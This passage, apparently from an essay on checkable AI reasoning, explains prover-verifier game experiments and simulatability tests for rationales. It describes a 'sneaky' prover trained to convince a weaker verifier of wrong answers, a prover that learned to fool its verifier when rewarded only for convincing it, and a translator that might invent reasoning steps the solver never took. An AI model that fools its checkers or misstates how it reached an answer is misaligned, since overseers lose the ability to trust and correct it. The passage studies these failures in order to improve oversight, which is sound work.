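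Usefulness tests therefore suit subjects where a wrong reason soon leads to a wrong answer. In the laptop example, readers could use a rationale to diagnose other machines that a technician had already examined. A rationale that taught them to stop looking after finding one fault would score badly on laptops with two faults. The test is expensive to run with people because each question requires a known answer, several related questions and readers who don't already know the answers.

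### Solutions that a weaker model can check

A third approach rewards a model for writing solutions whose errors would be easy to find. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model (the prover) to solve school mathematics problems and a much smaller one (the verifier) to judge whether the solutions were correct.

The prover had two roles. In its helpful role, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In its sneaky role, it earned reward for incorrect solutions that convinced it. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from all previous rounds, including the deceptive ones. The verifier became harder to fool, so the helpful prover had to write more convincing solutions.

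To see whether this helped people, the researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training the prover only for correctness made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. They judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those the prover wrote before any training, even though it now solved many more problems. But its accuracy was about 60%, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

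They also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, much as preference training rewards a model for satisfying a reward model. In early rounds, the prover learned to fool the verifier, and the prover's accuracy collapsed. Later verifiers took longer to fool, but contractors judged the solutions no more accurately, although this part was a pilot with design flaws. Human readers benefited only when the prover's reward also depended on known answers.

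The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked, but one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable. One as large as the prover didn't become more robust, and the solutions were hard for people to follow. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the other sizes might have worked with better settings. Their results are still a reason for caution about methods in which a model judges its own answers.

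Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the tax by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only to get the right answer, and a translator to rewrite each solution so that a verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer. The translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the solver's. A single model trained in roughly the original way reached only 22.3%, which Kim and Lee suggest may be partly because it had no space to reason before writing its solution. They didn't test the translations on people, but they observed that the translations became shorter and better organised.

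The translator may also produce less faithful rationales. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, which is a much weaker requirement than describing how the solver got there. A translator could meet it while replacing the solver's messy reasoning with neat steps the solver never took. That may be fine for a reader who only wants to check a sum, but it would be a problem for someone investigating why the solver makes a certain kind of mistake.

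Both experiments define a correct solution as one with the right final answer, so a solution in which two mistakes cancel out counts as correct. This is less of a problem in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. In other subjects, a developer would need to define correctness in terms of the reasons. In the laptop example, the sneaky prover could write rationales that name only one of the two faults the technician found, and the verifier would learn to look for the missing one. The matched pairs of rationales described earlier could be used to train this verifier. It would also need information that could reveal the second fault, such as test results, because it can't infer a missing cause from clear writing.

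### Questions without known answers

Simulatability is the only one of these tests that a developer could easily apply to a question like why Rome fell, because the others need an answer key. A tester could remove the plagues from a summary of Roman history and see whether the model's list of causes changed as its rationale implied. This would show whether the model's answer depended on the plagues. Developers would still need knowledgeable judges or a debate with sources to find out whether Rome's fall depended on them.

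A model trained to write checkable solutions in subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, medicine and computer repair, might also write more checkable rationales in other subjects, such as history. Kirchner and colleagues hope for this kind of transfer but didn't test it, and they trained on only one set of mathematics problems. Hase and Potts found that training on planted cues carried over to new cues and new datasets, but not to more varied changes in the question.
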